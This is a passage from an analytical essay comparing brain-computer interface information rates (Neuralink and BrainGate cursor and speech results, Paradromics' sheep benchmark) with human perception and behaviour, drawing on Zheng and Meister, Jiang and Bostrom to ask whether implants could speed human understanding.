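Counting the throw as part of the task would not raise the rate much. By Fitts's measure, hitting an 18-inch hoop from ten feet has a difficulty of log₂(240/18) = 3.7 bits. At one shot every two seconds, the choice and the aim together come to about 2.4 bits per second. Fitts devised the measure for arm movements, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that what the player enjoys has little to do with his information rate.

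The example is a reply to Zheng and Meister's practical advice. They point out that after decades of work on retinal implants, which stimulate nerve cells in the eye, all the users remain legally blind and the main companies behind the implants have closed. They recommend that a computer describe the scene aloud instead, naming the people and objects in it and saying where they are. Most paralysed people can hear and speak, so Zheng and Meister suggest that they dictate text and use a few spoken commands to steer an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body. They think such devices need to convey only a few bits per second, and that this rarely justifies drilling into someone's skull.

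Angle agrees that spoken descriptions are probably more useful to blind people today than an implant that produces 100 flashes of light. He also thinks voice-controlled exoskeletons would be a great idea. But he says that many paralysed people want to feel that they are moving the limb themselves, and that nobody who can see would swap vision for a narrator. He offers no survey of patients to support the first claim, but the second is plausible without one.

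Vision also lets a person choose which few bits to use after the whole scene has reached her eyes, a practical advantage that the information rate doesn't measure. A narrator has to choose for her in advance. At 160 words a minute, a 20-word description takes 7.5 seconds. In that time a sighted person can look at about 30 spots and change her mind about what matters after any of them. A blind person can ask the narrator questions, but each question and answer takes several more seconds.

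The same is true of movement. Jiang notes that a narrow link may distinguish only a few commands, such as left, right, click and stop. A wider one can estimate the speed, force and path of a reach and the shape of the grip, so the user can correct the movement as it happens. He also cites an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the brain gave a person a sense of touch and improved their control of a robotic arm. Wide links can therefore help people do things better as well as enjoy them more.

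Zheng and Meister's advice makes sense for many people now, because spoken interfaces work and need no surgery. It is weaker as a forecast of what people will want once implants improve.

### How much of the scene people see

Angle's case rests partly on the richness of experience, which Zheng and Meister think people overrate. A person's ability to see fine detail and colour drops steeply a few degrees from the centre of their gaze, even though the whole room seems sharp and colourful when they look around it. A reader can check this by staring at one letter on a page and counting how many letters they can recognise on either side.

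Zheng and Meister borrow the term "subjective inflation" from other researchers to describe this illusion. They explain that the edges of a scene seem detailed because people find detail wherever they look. Another of their tests is to ask dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table, which usually shows how little the guests took in.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how far the illusion goes. The philosopher Ned Block argues that people experience more than they can report. He relies heavily on an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly flashed three rows of four letters, and people could name only about four of the twelve. When a tone played just after the letters vanished to indicate which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. They must therefore have held about nine letters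 for a moment. Block thinks they consciously saw nearly all the letters, but most faded before they could name them.

Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher disagreed in a 2016 paper that Zheng and Meister cite, arguing that people see more than the handful of objects they can name, but much less than they think. They say the brain keeps a rough summary of the rest of the scene, such as the general colour and texture of a hedge, and people mistake the summary for detail.

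Sperling's experiment involved few bits on either view. Each letter was one of about 20 consonants and so carried about 4.3 bits, which means people named about 17 bits' worth of letters and briefly held about 39. If Block is right, they experienced a little over twice as much as they could report. Sperling asked only about the letters, so the experiment can't show how much else people saw, but it doesn't support the idea that they experience anything like the billion bits per second that reach the eyes.

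The illusion could make visual implants easier to design. A device that tracked the user's gaze might need to supply fine detail only where the user was looking and a coarse summary everywhere else. Angle also suggests stimulating areas further along the brain's visual pathway, where a sensation might feel rich and detailed but need much less data. This is speculative, and the link would still be far wider than a telephone call, though narrower than one carrying a full copy of the eye's signal.

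But the illusion is a poor reason to prefer narration, because a blind person may also want the impression of a detailed world that sighted people enjoy. Angle writes that people who remember their children's faces will find little consolation in learning that much of the memory was subjective inflation.

### Why the gains should shrink

Jiang (2026) expects widening a link to bring large gains at first and much smaller ones later. He uses the term "BCI I/O myth" for the contrary assumption that human expression and understanding will speed up in proportion to the hardware.

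The early gains come from bypassing a damaged spinal cord, sparing the user the effort of moving, and recording more neurons, which reduces errors. Angle compares the recording to a police camera's picture of a number plate. The picture must be sharp for the plate's few characters to be legible, but extra sharpness adds nothing once they are.

Cursor control may already gain little from wider links. According to MIT Technology Review, scientists can move a cursor by recording a few neurons, and recording more typically brings diminishing returns. Speech is harder to decode. Angle told the magazine that speech implants clearly needed more electrodes, and he expected that a thousand would make them as good as a phone at transcribing speech. That would be a large gain for someone who can't speak, but it would only bring her back to the rate other people already have.

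Jiang attributes the later slowdown partly to the way people act. Someone who picks up a cup makes one decision, and her body handles most of the details. Language is similar, because a few words can call on everything the speakers already share. A BCI can carry out such decisions faster, but the person still has to make them.

Jiang gives no numbers for the slowdown, but a simple example shows how it would work. Suppose a paralysed woman takes one second to decide on a ten-bit message, four seconds to send it through her present device, and half a second to check it. The table shows the effect of speeding up only the sending.

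| Speed of sending | Seconds per message | Bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present device | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 times faster | 1.54 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.504 | 6.6 |

The first tenfold improvement almost triples her rate, and the next hundredfold improvement raises it by only a quarter. This assumes that she can't decide or check any faster, which Zheng and Meister's evidence supports. She would do somewhat better if she could plan the next message while the device sent the current one, as typists read ahead.

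Jiang's main addition to the argument is the checking step, in which the user must confirm that a decoded signal is hers and be willing to take responsibility for it. Law and ordinary conversation depend on this, since people hold one another to what they meant to say, not to every thought they had. A wider recording would let the user say more, but it would also pick up more of the words she was only reading, imagining or holding back, so she would have more to check.

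Predictive software could save her some work by drafting whole sentences. But to be sure a letter says what she means, she has to read it, and people read only about twice as fast as an advanced typist types. The gain is larger only if she lets the software write things she hasn't read.

Jiang may overstate how often people need to confirm what they say. Speakers don't approve each word before saying it, and they correct themselves afterwards if they notice a mistake. People also reveal a good deal unintentionally through their faces and tone of voice. A user could give a link standing permission to report her fatigue or confusion, and an AI tutor could then repeat an explanation before she asked. Angle told MIT Technology Review that electrodes might even pick up information people are not consciously aware of. A link could usefully transmit this kind of data far faster than ten bits per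 second. The data would help the AI adapt to the user, but it would not let her give instructions any faster.

Medical devices that need no instructions from the patient are the clearest case for high bandwidth. Jiang points to implants that detect abnormal brain activity in people with epilepsy or Parkinson's disease and respond with electrical stimulation. The patient doesn't select or confirm anything, so the speed of her thoughts doesn't limit how much a device can usefully record.

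### Describing a face

Some messages might pass faster as pictures than as words. MIT Technology Review gave the example of a mugging victim describing her attacker to a police artist, as an exception to its sources' doubts about faster conversation. One of those sources, Lee Miller, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, called it "folly" to think that wiring two people together would beat speech.

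Picking out one face among the eight billion people alive takes about 33 bits (log₂ 8,000,000,000), which a speaker at 13 bits per second could convey in under three seconds if English had a separate name for every face. She takes much longer mainly because English describes faces badly. Most people would struggle to describe how their brother's nose differs from their cousin's.

A better code could therefore help her without surgery or higher throughput. Software could show her eight faces at a time and ask which was most like the attacker. Each perfect choice would supply three bits, so eleven choices would supply all 33 bits in about half a minute, at three seconds a choice. She would need more rounds in practice, because real witnesses make mistakes and the faces would never divide the possibilities so evenly.

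An implant that read the picture from her brain might be quicker still, and it could easily meet Jiang's requirement. She would look at the decoded face and could tell at a glance whether it was the man. The implant might record millions of bits per second, but she would only have to answer "yes" or "no".

MIT Technology Review cites Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins joined at the head who share part of their brains, as evidence that brains can share pictures. People have claimed that each twin can see through the other's eyes, which would mean sharing signals that leave the retina at about 10 million bits per second. If the claim is true, one brain can use another's visual signals. But the twins' brains grew together from before birth, and the signals come from a scene in front of an eye, whereas the victim has only a memory.

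Her memory may also contain less than she thinks, for the same reason that the edges of her vision seem sharper than they are. A decoder trained on thousands of photographs would still produce a complete face, adding a typical nose if she never noticed the real one, and she might accept the result because it looked convincing. Researchers could check for this by showing volunteers a stranger's photograph, decoding the face from memory a day later, and asking other people to pick the stranger out of a line-up using only the decoded picture.

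## How fast brain implants have carried information out

In results reported so far, brain implants have carried information out of people about as fast as a healthy body does, or more slowly. The best user of a brain-controlled cursor scores slightly higher than people usually do with a mouse, while the fastest speech implants reach about half the speed of conversation. These results fit Zheng and Meister's prediction, but they are a weaker test of it than they seem. Nearly all these devices decode movements the user is trying to make, which ties their speed to the body's.

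### The grid task

The usual test of a cursor shows a grid of squares on a screen. One square lights up, the user moves the cursor there and selects it, and another square lights up at random. Researchers score the result as an achieved bitrate:

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − E) / t

N is the number of squares, C the number of correct selections, E the number of wrong ones and t the time in seconds. If there are more wrong selections than correct ones, the score is zero. The formula makes most sense for typing on an on-screen keyboard, because one key has to be "delete", which leaves N − 1 for the text, and each mistake takes an extra selection to undo.

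Suppose someone works for a minute on a grid of 36 squares and selects 50 correctly and 5 wrongly. Each selection is worth log₂ 35 = 5.13 bits, and the net number of correct selections is 45, or 0.75 a second. The score is

5.13 × 0.75 = 3.8 bits/s

This is close to an information rate in Shannon's sense. If one selection in ten is wrong, the formula gives 4.1 bits per attempt on this grid, while the mutual information is 4.2 bits if the mistakes fall on the other squares at random.

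In 2017, three paralysed people in a Stanford trial reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second using brain implants. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* describes the top score as four times the previous record. Salahuddin and Gao (2021), in *Signal Generation, Acquisition, and Processing in Brain Machine Interfaces*, still put implants at under 3 bits per second, scalp electrodes at no more than 0.5, and tapping a finger at 10.

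Neuralink's first user, Noland Arbaugh, went well past those scores. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, he reached about 8 bits per second and then, 133 days after his surgery, 9.51. By then only about 15 per cent of the implant's 1,024 electrodes, or roughly 150, were active.

On 2 October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, up from its previous best of 10.39. The Polish technology site Chip.pl reports that a participant known as P15 set the new record, that six participants set personal records, and that three of them beat the old company record.

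Neuralink said the score exceeded "the performance of most able-bodied people". In January, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), the company had put able-bodied people using a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. On that basis, P15's score is 13 per cent above the top of the range. ETV Bharat's *ಎಲಾನ್ ಮಸ್ಕ್ ಕಂಪನಿ ವಿಶ್ವ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company has checked the comparison. Neuralink released the result as a technical update, without peer review.

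Even if the numbers are right, the comparison is between the best score of a very practised user and the typical score of people who may never have seen the task. Neuralink's volunteers have used their implants for over 50,000 hours in total, and The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Arbaugh alone accounts for more than 9,000. Someone who had practised the grid with a mouse for that long would probably also beat 10. P15's score is within the range that Fitts's practised subjects reached with their forearms.

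The improvement came from software. Neurons drift relative to the electrodes and change how they fire, so a decoder that works well may work badly within days. Neuralink trained a model on the recorded hours to find recurring patterns in the spikes, without labels for what the user was trying to do, and then built its cursor decoders on top of that model. The practical benefit may be bigger than the record. Participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating their decoders, and some now need about 10. One experiment used a decoder that was 20 months old.

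Neuralink also hopes to pool recordings from many people so that a new user could start with a ready-made decoder. According to Chip.pl, models trained on pooled data have not yet improved live performance. However, The News International reports that a model built for participant P9 beat P2's usual decoder after Neuralink changed only 1 per cent of the model's weights. Both reports could be true if Neuralink ran the P2 test on recordings rather than live, but neither makes clear whether it did.

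### A cursor that jumps

An ordinary decoder estimates many times a second which way the user is trying to move and how fast, and moves the cursor to match. The implant replaces the muscles but still imitates a hand moving a mouse, so it would be surprising if it were much faster than a hand, however fast the user thinks.

Neuralink has also shown what it calls a teleporting cursor. The software tries to recognise which target the user wants and puts the cursor there at once, without decoding a path. This is a fair test of Musk's claim that the body is the constraint, because it removes cursor travel from the task. If travel was limiting users, their scores should rise sharply.

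How far they could leap depends on how long people take to notice the target. On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, each selection is worth 9.8 bits, so a score of 11.32 means one net selection every 0.87 seconds. Suppose the user takes 0.4 seconds to see the new square and 0.47 to reach and select it. If a perfect jump cut the 0.47 to 0.1, her score would rise to

9.8 bits / 0.5 s = 19.6 bits/s

That is less than double, much like the gain that a perfect link would have given the blindfolded cube solver.

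A high score would be better evidence than a low one. If the jumping cursor reached 30 bits per second, Musk could say that movement had been the main constraint, at least for pointing. If it stayed near 11, the decoder could be the cause, since it has to find one square in 900 from a short burst of noisy activity. Even a high score would not show that people could compose messages that fast, because the computer picks the target.

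Neuralink's announcement listed the teleporting cursor and the record as separate results and gave no bit rate for the cursor. If the cursor's rate had been much higher than 11.32 bits per second, the company would presumably have led with it.

### Handwriting, typing and speech

For text and speech, dividing words per minute by 12, as for typists, gives bits per second. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, gives speeds of 36 words a minute for typing on a phone and 160 for natural conversation, which come to about 3 and 13 bits per second.

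The first fast text implants decoded attempted hand movements. In 2021 a device that decoded attempted handwriting reached 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. It came from BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals that has run implant trials for two decades. A later BrainGate device decodes attempted finger movements on an imaginary QWERTY keyboard. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* describes two users, the faster of whom typed 110 characters a minute, or 1.8 bits per second, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Calibrating the device took as few as 30 practice sentences.

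Speech implants record from the part of the motor cortex that controls the face, mouth and throat while the user tries to speak. Two groups reported large gains in 2023. A Stanford team decoded 62 words a minute from a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) decoded 78 words a minute from a severely paralysed woman. Both devices got about a quarter of the words wrong, but the UCSF decoder had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, compared with 125,000 for Stanford's.

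The best peer-reviewed speech result since then is from Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes one participant, Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old man with ALS. He used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, kept a full-time job and produced 1,960,163 words at an average of 56 a minute. When the team asked him to say sentences shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. In his own conversations, where only he knew what he meant to say, he judged 92 per cent of the sentences to be at least mostly correct.

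Neuralink announced a faster result on 28 October 2026, but with much less detail. One participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with a vocabulary of the same size and 5.8 per cent of words wrong. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that the trial will recruit about six people, that its main purpose is to check safety over 12 months, and that the company has not said what kind of task the participant was doing. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, adds that nobody outside the company knows whether 75 is an average or a peak, or whether the sentences were set in advance. Reading out prepared sentences is easier than talking because the speaker doesn't have to think of what to say.

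The next table converts these results to bits per second. The last column subtracts errors as the grid score does, so each wrong word cancels a correct one. This correction roughly accounts for the time a user would spend fixing mistakes.

| Implant | Words a minute | Words wrong | Bits per second | After subtracting errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford speech, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
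| San Francisco speech, 2023 | 78 | 25% | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Typing by attempted finger movement | 22 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Davis speech, 2026 | 56 | under 1% on set sentences | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Neuralink speech, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 6.3 | 5.5 |

Speech implants have become far more accurate since 2023, but no faster. The best are comfortably faster than typing on a phone, but conversation is more than twice as fast, and an advanced typist 60 per cent faster, than Neuralink's result.

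Brain implants have been slow partly because the user sets the pace. The typing researchers say this about their device, and the speech implants also wait for the user to attempt each word. Those attempts may be slow and effortful for someone with ALS. A healthier speaker might communicate faster with the same hardware, but probably not faster than by talking.

These devices read the brain's commands to the mouth, so their results can't rule out the faster inner stream that Musk describes. Jiang notes that researchers have also begun to reconstruct meaning from imagined language, and a decoder that does this would be a better test of Musk's claim.

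Harrell's two million words give some idea of how much people have to say when a link is always available. At 56 words a minute, they took about 580 hours, or 15 per cent of the 3,800 hours he used the device. His speech averaged about 0.7 bits per second over that whole time. He also used the implant as a mouse, so the link was not idle when he wasn't speaking. Even so, a speech decoder ten times as fast would have saved him at most 525 hours.

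Neuralink is trying another way to let users do more with a few words. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports that, during a 72-hour session at a participant's home, the company's engineers let him think "Hey Neuralink", describe a task and leave Grok, an AI made by another of Musk's companies, to operate the computer. His own information rate stays the same, but he no longer has to make the clicks that carry out his request.

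### Why the cursor seems faster than speech

By these figures, P15's cursor, at 11.32 bits per second, is nearly twice as fast as the best speech implant, but people would still choose the speech implant for a conversation. Each grid selection counts for the maximum number of bits because every square is equally likely, whereas most letters of English are easy to guess and so carry less information.

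If P15 used the cursor to type on a screen with 26 letters, a space and a delete key, each selection would count as log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits. At 11.32 bits per second, P15 would select 2.4 characters a second, or 29 words a minute. At about one bit per character, that is only 2.4 bits per second of English, because letters in a sentence are easier to predict than random squares. Predictive text would speed up the typing.

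Conversely, speech implants can look faster if the calculation ignores how predictable English is. If every word in a 125,000-word vocabulary were equally likely, each would carry 17 bits, and Neuralink's 75 words a minute would come to 21 bits per second. That is more than the 13 for natural conversation, but only because the lower figure is adjusted for predictability. Without that adjustment, natural speech would come to 45 bits per second.

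### Two hundred bits per second from a sheep

Paradromics claims a much higher rate for its own implant, Connexus. The preprint *SONIC* (2025) reports more than 200 bits per second in sheep. The company calls this the highest rate reported for any BCI.

Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025) placed implants in two sheep's auditory cortex, the part of the brain that handles sound, and played rapid sequences of pure tones. A neural network guessed each tone from the brain activity 10 to 60 milliseconds after the tone began. The information rate was the mutual information per second between the tones played and the tones guessed. Their paper, *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, reports mean rates of 201.9 bits per second for one sheep and 230.1 for the other, nine to ten months after surgery.

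The researchers chose pitches to suit the neurons near the electrodes and found that tones of about 10 milliseconds worked best. At 100 tones per second, telling four pitches apart perfectly would give two bits per tone, or 200 bits per second, which is about what the decoder achieved.

The benchmark measures how much information can be decoded from neural activity. The sheep didn't choose the tones, and they didn't need to understand them or even pay attention. All the information came from the loudspeaker, and a microphone could have picked it up. The researchers designed the benchmark this way so that neither the animal's behaviour nor the difficulty of a task would limit the score, which makes it useful for comparing devices.

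Paradromics' *Think Fast* nevertheless compares the result with human trials and claims a rate 10 to 20 times higher than Neuralink or BrainGate has shown. Those trials measured how quickly a person could hit targets, so the comparison is between a property of an electrode array and a property of a user. A Neuralink implant in a sheep's auditory cortex might also score far above 11. Paradromics cautions that performance on its benchmark can't be expected to carry over directly to other uses.

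The company makes a fairer comparison with speech. It puts transcribed speech at about 40 bits per second and argues that a device with a capacity of 200 should be more than enough. This is a reasonable argument that the hardware won't limit a speech implant, but it gives no reason to think a person will speak through one at 200 bits per second.

### Why a decoder needs more signal than it puts out

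The spare capacity still matters because a brain signal is a very unreliable way to send a bit. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second when a user wants to go left and 15 times when she wants to go right. In a tenth of a second, it fires on average once for left and 1.5 times for right. Spikes come irregularly, so the decoder can learn almost nothing from a single count.

If the decoder added up the counts of about 110 such neurons, each firing independently, it would get the direction right 99 times in 100. Checking 110 neurons every millisecond for a tenth of a second takes 11,000 yes-or-no readings to produce one bit. Real neurons are harder to decode, since neighbours tend to fire together and many have nothing to do with the task. The N1 may therefore reasonably need a megabit per second of spike data to provide 11 bits per second of cursor control.

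Faster decoding requires more neurons. With half the time for each decision, the decoder in the example would need about 220 for the same accuracy. Paradromics found a similar trade-off in its sheep, with rates of over 200 bits per second at a delay of 56 milliseconds and over 100 at 11 milliseconds. Short delays matter to users even when the bit rate is low. In the company's Super Mario demonstration, play became clumsy with a delay of 200 milliseconds and impossible with 500.

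A designer can also use spare capacity to improve accuracy. Paradromics gave each letter of the alphabet its own sequence of five tones and played text to a sheep in this code. Five tones carry about 10 bits at the benchmark rate, far more than a letter needs, so the decoder could recover a letter even when it misidentified a tone. If each tone lasted 10 milliseconds, the text came out at 20 letters a second. That is about 240 words a minute, which fits the company's comparison to a skilled reader, but it is only 20 bits per second of English. The code used the other nine-tenths of the capacity to prevent errors and to send letters that a reader could have guessed.

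Extra signal may explain why devices with similar speeds differ so much in use. Paradromics notes that the San Francisco team recorded from a grid on the surface of the brain, which averages the activity of many neurons, while Stanford and Davis put electrodes inside the cortex. It says surface grids limit users to smaller vocabularies and cause delays of several seconds. The company sells the kind of device it recommends, but the San Francisco team's 1,024-word vocabulary fits its account. Perkins and colleagues also suggest using surplus capacity to detect signs that the user has noticed an error, or to decode several things she is doing at once.

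When the researchers discarded electrodes at random, the rate of neural information from the sheep fell. The rate increased with the number of electrodes and had not levelled off at 420, the most they used. Paradromics expects further gains from fitting in up to about ten times as many.

Cursor scores seem much less sensitive to the number of electrodes. Arbaugh scored 9.51 bits per second with about 150 working electrodes, and the record is only 19 per cent higher after two more years of work on the software. This comparison is loose because the scores come from different people with different decoders. A cleaner experiment would take one practised user, switch off electrodes at random as Paradromics did, and find how many electrodes it takes for the grid score to stop rising. If the score levelled off at 200 electrodes while the decodable information kept climbing, the user or the task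 would be limiting the score, and adding electrodes would not raise it.

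## Whether writing into the brain could raise the rate of understanding

A merger with AI would need information to flow into the person as well as out. If the AI did most of the thinking, its owner would have to understand its conclusions to have any say over them. Musk accepts that people would need implants to take in signals much faster than they now read or listen. Implants that write into the brain could help if people take things in slowly because their eyes and ears deliver too little. But if the delay comes later, while the brain works out what the signals mean, faster input would mostly leave more signals waiting to be understood.

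### What the eyes and ears already deliver

Cones are the cells in the eye that people rely on for daylight and colour vision, and each turns the light falling on it into a voltage. Zheng and Meister calculate a cone's capacity from the size of that voltage and how quickly it can change. It ranges over about 100 millivolts and fluctuates at random by about 1, so a single reading can distinguish about 100 levels and carries log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The voltage can vary at up to about 20 cycles a second, which allows 40 independent readings a second:

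40 readings/s × 6.64 bits ≈ 270 bits/s

An eye has about 6 million cones, which together could carry 1.6 gigabits per second.

The optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, carries much less. It has about a million fibres, and a very strong image can make them fire 50 times a second on average. At 2 bits per spike, the nerve could carry at most 100 megabits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite an older, lower estimate of about 10 megabits per second. Researchers reached it by estimating the output of a guinea pig's retina at 875,000 bits per second and scaling that up to the million fibres in a person's optic nerve. *The restless brain* gives lower figures still, with one megabit per second leaving the eye and 10 kilobits per second reaching the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal.

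The estimates differ partly because a nerve's information rate depends on what the eye is looking at. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports averages of 13 and 21 bits per second per cell for two groups of output cells in guinea pigs, but only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashes of light. A million fibres at those rates would carry between 2 and 21 megabits per second. The table compares the estimates with reading, at about 20 bits per second.

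| Stage | Bits per second | Multiple of the reading rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cones of one eye, at capacity | 1.6 billion | 80 million |
| Optic nerve, with every fibre firing hard | 100 million | 5 million |
| Optic nerve, scaled up from guinea pigs | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Optic nerve, according to *The restless brain* | 1 million | 50,000 |
| Input layer of the visual cortex, same source | 10,000 | 500 |
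| Reading at 238 words a minute | 20 | 1 |

Zheng and Meister divide the billion bits per second that the senses gather by the ten bits per second of human behaviour, and call the result, 100 million, the "sifting number". The ratio is somewhat unfair because it compares what the cones could carry with what a person actually does. Neighbouring cones usually receive nearly the same light, so much of their signal is redundant. The ratio at the optic nerve is lower, between 100,000 and 10 million.

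Even a ratio of that size doesn't prove that delivery is fast enough. A photograph of a page may take millions of bits and the words on it only a few thousand, so the eye could be delivering mostly useless detail and very little text. A reader recognises only 7 to 9 letters at each glance.

Comparing vision with hearing gives better evidence. Estimates from the 1980s, which Xie and Alanwar reproduce, put vision at 10 million bits per second and hearing at 100,000. That is a hundredfold difference, yet people read only about one and a half times as fast as they comfortably listen.

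Telephone calls are further evidence that input bandwidth does not set the speed of understanding. CD-quality audio carries about 700,000 bits per second. Telephone systems cut this by at least 96 per cent, to between 4,750 and 23,850, yet speech stays intelligible and callers follow each other at the normal pace.

### Bostrom's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that implants would do little for healthy people. He wrote that the eye already delivers nearly 10 million bits per second, and that a large part of the brain specialises in extracting meaning from them. Sending in more data would hardly speed up thinking or learning unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it. Those parts make up almost all of the brain, so upgrading them would amount to building an artificial general intelligence, and there would be no reason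 to put that inside somebody's head.

*SRG 4*, notes for an online reading group on the book, lists two more of his reasons. Brain surgery carries substantial health risks, and the body's own ways of getting information in and out are hard to compete with.

Even Paradromics, for all its commercial interest in wide links, writes that "increasing sensory input is unlikely to raise our cognitive throughput."

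The blogger mdserruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, points out that humans and bonobos have much the same eyes and ears, so bandwidth can't explain why humans understand so much more. Xie and Alanwar mention Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up with spoken English and a keyboard of symbols, and who understood new spoken sentences about as well as a two-year-old child. This shows that high-bandwidth input isn't enough for understanding, but it leaves open whether a human brain, which can do far more with what it hears, could use more input than it already gets.

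The weakest step in Bostrom's argument is the claim that the upgrade would have to cover almost the whole brain. Understanding a sentence takes several stages, and if one is much slower than the rest, a device might need to replace only that one. Some people with dyslexia struggle to read a page but easily follow a recording of it, so recognising written words must be their slow stage.

For fluent readers the possible gain looks smaller. At 238 words a minute, a reader spends about 250 milliseconds on each word. Suppose that recognising the word takes 100 milliseconds and that understanding can't begin until recognition is finished. An implant that delivered the word already recognised would cut the time to 150 milliseconds, or 400 words a minute (33 bits per second). The true gain would be less, because people probably overlap the two stages, as typists do when they read ahead.

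### Placing a meaning directly

The best reply to Bostrom for Musk's side is that an implant might bypass the senses and place finished meaning in the brain, in a form close to the brain's own, so that the brain wouldn't have to decode it. Musk's "consensual telepathy" would need such an implant. Bostrom's objection assumes that the new data would arrive raw, like input from an extra pair of eyes.

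According to SRG 4, Bostrom thinks that downloading from one brain to another is infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Xie and Alanwar cite supporting evidence. Researchers asked 100 people about common nouns such as "penguin" and found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for each noun. The people assumed that everyone else shared their own meaning.

But Xie and Alanwar also cite evidence that brains have a good deal in common. A listener's brain activity becomes coupled to the speaker's during a story, and the coupling disappears when the listener fails to understand. When speakers of English, Chinese and French heard the same story, researchers could map their brain activity into one shared space of concepts. A system that had learned how each brain differs from the shared pattern could perhaps translate between them, and AI is good at finding this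 kind of mapping. Bostrom's objection therefore shows that direct transfer is difficult but doesn't rule it out.

Even with a perfect translator, a harder problem remains, which is giving a person a concept she doesn't have. If she already has the concept, the implant only has to bring it to mind. A word already does that with a few bits, so the implant would save the time it takes to hear or read the word. If she doesn't have the concept, the implant must build it by changing the connections between her neurons until it fits what she already knows.

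Suppose an AI has found a proof and its owner wants to understand why it works. She knows what a prime number is, and an implant could bring that to mind quickly. But to understand the proof, she has to see how each step follows from the ones before. Zheng and Meister's evidence suggests that she would take these steps one at a time, however they reached her brain. The implant could much more easily make her feel sure that the proof was right, but that would be much worse, because she would have the AI's conclusion without any way to check it.

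### Skills and facts

Jiang considers whether embodied skills such as playing the piano, swimming and riding a bicycle could be written directly into the brain. He uses the term "input myth" for the belief that enough stimulation could produce a complete ability at once, as if it were a file.

Suppose a device copied the brain activity of a concert pianist into a beginner. The pianist's commands fit her hands, her muscle strength and the way her fingers feel the keys. She also corrects small errors as she plays, using predictions about sound and touch that she has built up over years. The copy would work only if all of these matched in the beginner. If his fingers were shorter, the commands that take hers to the right key would leave his short of it.

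The same problem is sharper for cycling, because balance depends on the rider's eyes, inner ear and posture, and on the bicycle. A learner wobbles, feels the wobble and corrects it, repeating this until rider and bicycle settle into a stable pattern. Jiang argues that the skill consists of that pattern, so a recording of the brain alone would capture only part of it.

Jiang's argument is convincing against copying but weaker against a custom design. An AI might one day model the beginner's own hands and work out which connections in his brain would let him play. It would need precise measurements of how his body responds to commands, and the obvious way to get them is to measure him as he moves, which is itself practice. Jiang expects that richer feedback and well-timed stimulation could shorten training, so an implant might considerably reduce the hours at the piano without making them unnecessary.

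Jiang treats facts and abstract ideas as a separate question, but they matter more than skills for keeping up with AI. A fact looks much more like a file than a skill does, because it doesn't depend on physical traits such as finger length.

An English speaker learning 10,000 Hungarian words has to take in about 300,000 bits. A six-letter word carries about 18 bits at 3 bits a letter, and linking it to one of 10,000 meanings takes another 13, for a total of about 30 bits a word. At ten bits per second she could take in the whole vocabulary in just over eight hours. In practice people need years, because they forget most of the words and have to go over them again.

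Lasting knowledge therefore builds up far more slowly than the ten-bit limit allows, and a device that made new memories stick could help a great deal without anyone thinking faster. This seems to be the most promising use of writing into the brain for healthy people, though it is not the benefit Musk describes. Such a device would help a student learn chemistry in a year instead of three, but she would still follow an explanation at her current speed.

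### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, are the nearest thing to two people with a direct link between their brains. Dominus (2011) spent five days with the family when the girls were four and described them in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, believed that a strand of tissue connected one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most sensory signals to the cortex.

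When the twins were two, Cochrane covered Krista's eyes, glued electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. The electrodes picked up a strong response from the back of Krista's brain, where it assembles images. The test also worked with the twins' roles reversed. Cochrane didn't publish the results, and some neuroscientists consider such recordings too imprecise to show which part of the brain is responding. Most would still accept a response in the covered twin as a sign of some connection between the twins' brains.

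The other evidence consists of anecdotes. Dominus saw one girl name a toy that only her sister could see, and point without looking to the place where someone was touching her sister. At other times the girls failed. Once, their neurologist handed Tatiana a toy turkey out of Krista's sight and asked Krista what her sister was holding. Krista said "Robin?", which the neurologist thought remarkably close. David Carmel, a neuroscientist at New York University, suggested that one twin might simply feel tiny movements of her sister's head and learn what they usually meant.

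The girls were four when Dominus wrote, and nobody had done controlled studies. Oxford University Press reported on its blog, when they were the same age, that such studies were under way.

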